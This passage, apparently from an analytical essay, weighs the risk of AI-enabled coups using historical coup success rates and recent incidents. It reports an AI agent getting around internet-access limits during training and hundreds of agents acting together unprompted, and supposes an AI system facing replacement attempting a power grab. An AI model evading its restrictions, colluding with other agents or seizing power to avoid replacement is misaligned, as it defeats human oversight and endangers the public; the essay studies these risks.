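Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and the company announced a much wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

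Defenders reacted within weeks, but the September incident shows that their first round of changes was not enough or did not cover the same weakness. It is too early to say whether the second round will be enough. The incidents also bear on whether a power grab would attract followers, because hundreds of agents took part in something nobody had told them to do. Their aim was narrow, however, and agents that cooperate to understand a test might not cooperate to seize power.

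Whether a warning leads to lasting rules may depend on who has a plan ready. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that crises make new policies possible, but that governments often adopt whatever is already available and looks easy. After Sierra Leone's failed coup of 1971, for example, Siaka Stevens proposed the force he already wanted. His case also shows that the measures a frightened government adopts may serve the ruler more than the country. After an AI incident, a government might bring all advanced AI under one authority, which Forethought warns would make an AI-enabled coup easier.

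### Why the one-half rate is not a forecast

Plotters with no practice succeed about half the time, but that figure is an average over attempts they had already judged worth making, so it doesn't by itself imply that a first power grab with or by AI has an even chance. The commenter who compared takeover attempts with wars also uses 50 percent as an example, but the match is a coincidence, because there the figure reflects not knowing which side is stronger when one of the two has to win.

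The figure also covers only events that meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup. That definition would exclude a coup by the head of an AI company, who is not part of the state, and one by a sitting president, which is a self-coup. Of Forethought's three likely kinds of plotter, only military officials clearly fit it. Even for them, the average combines elite officers and combat officers, whose success rates differ, and nobody knows which group an officer with a loyal AI force would resemble.

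The success rate would also change with the plotters' stakes. The head of a successful AI company is rich, free and influential without a coup. If that is worth 60 to him on the scale used above, he needs an 80 percent chance of success to justify an attempt. If he is careful, he would rarely try, but would usually succeed when he did. An AI system facing replacement might accept a 10 percent chance, and such attempts would usually fail. Overconfidence would lower the success rate in both cases. To use the success rate of past coups, a forecaster would need to know these stakes and how well the plotters judged their chances.

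The risk of a successful coup also depends on how likely an attempt is, which a success rate does not measure. If AI-enabled coup attempts succeed half the time, a 2 percent chance that somebody attempts one in a given country within ten years means a 1 percent risk of a successful coup, and a 40 percent chance means a 20 percent risk. The coup record cannot narrow that range, because it contains no AI-enabled attempts.

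Success means something different in each case. Many plotters who passed the seven-day test lost power within a few years. Forethought fears a ruler nobody could remove because he no longer needed anyone's cooperation, and Yudkowsky fears the death of everyone. For outcomes like these, even a chance far below one half would be a reason to act beforehand.
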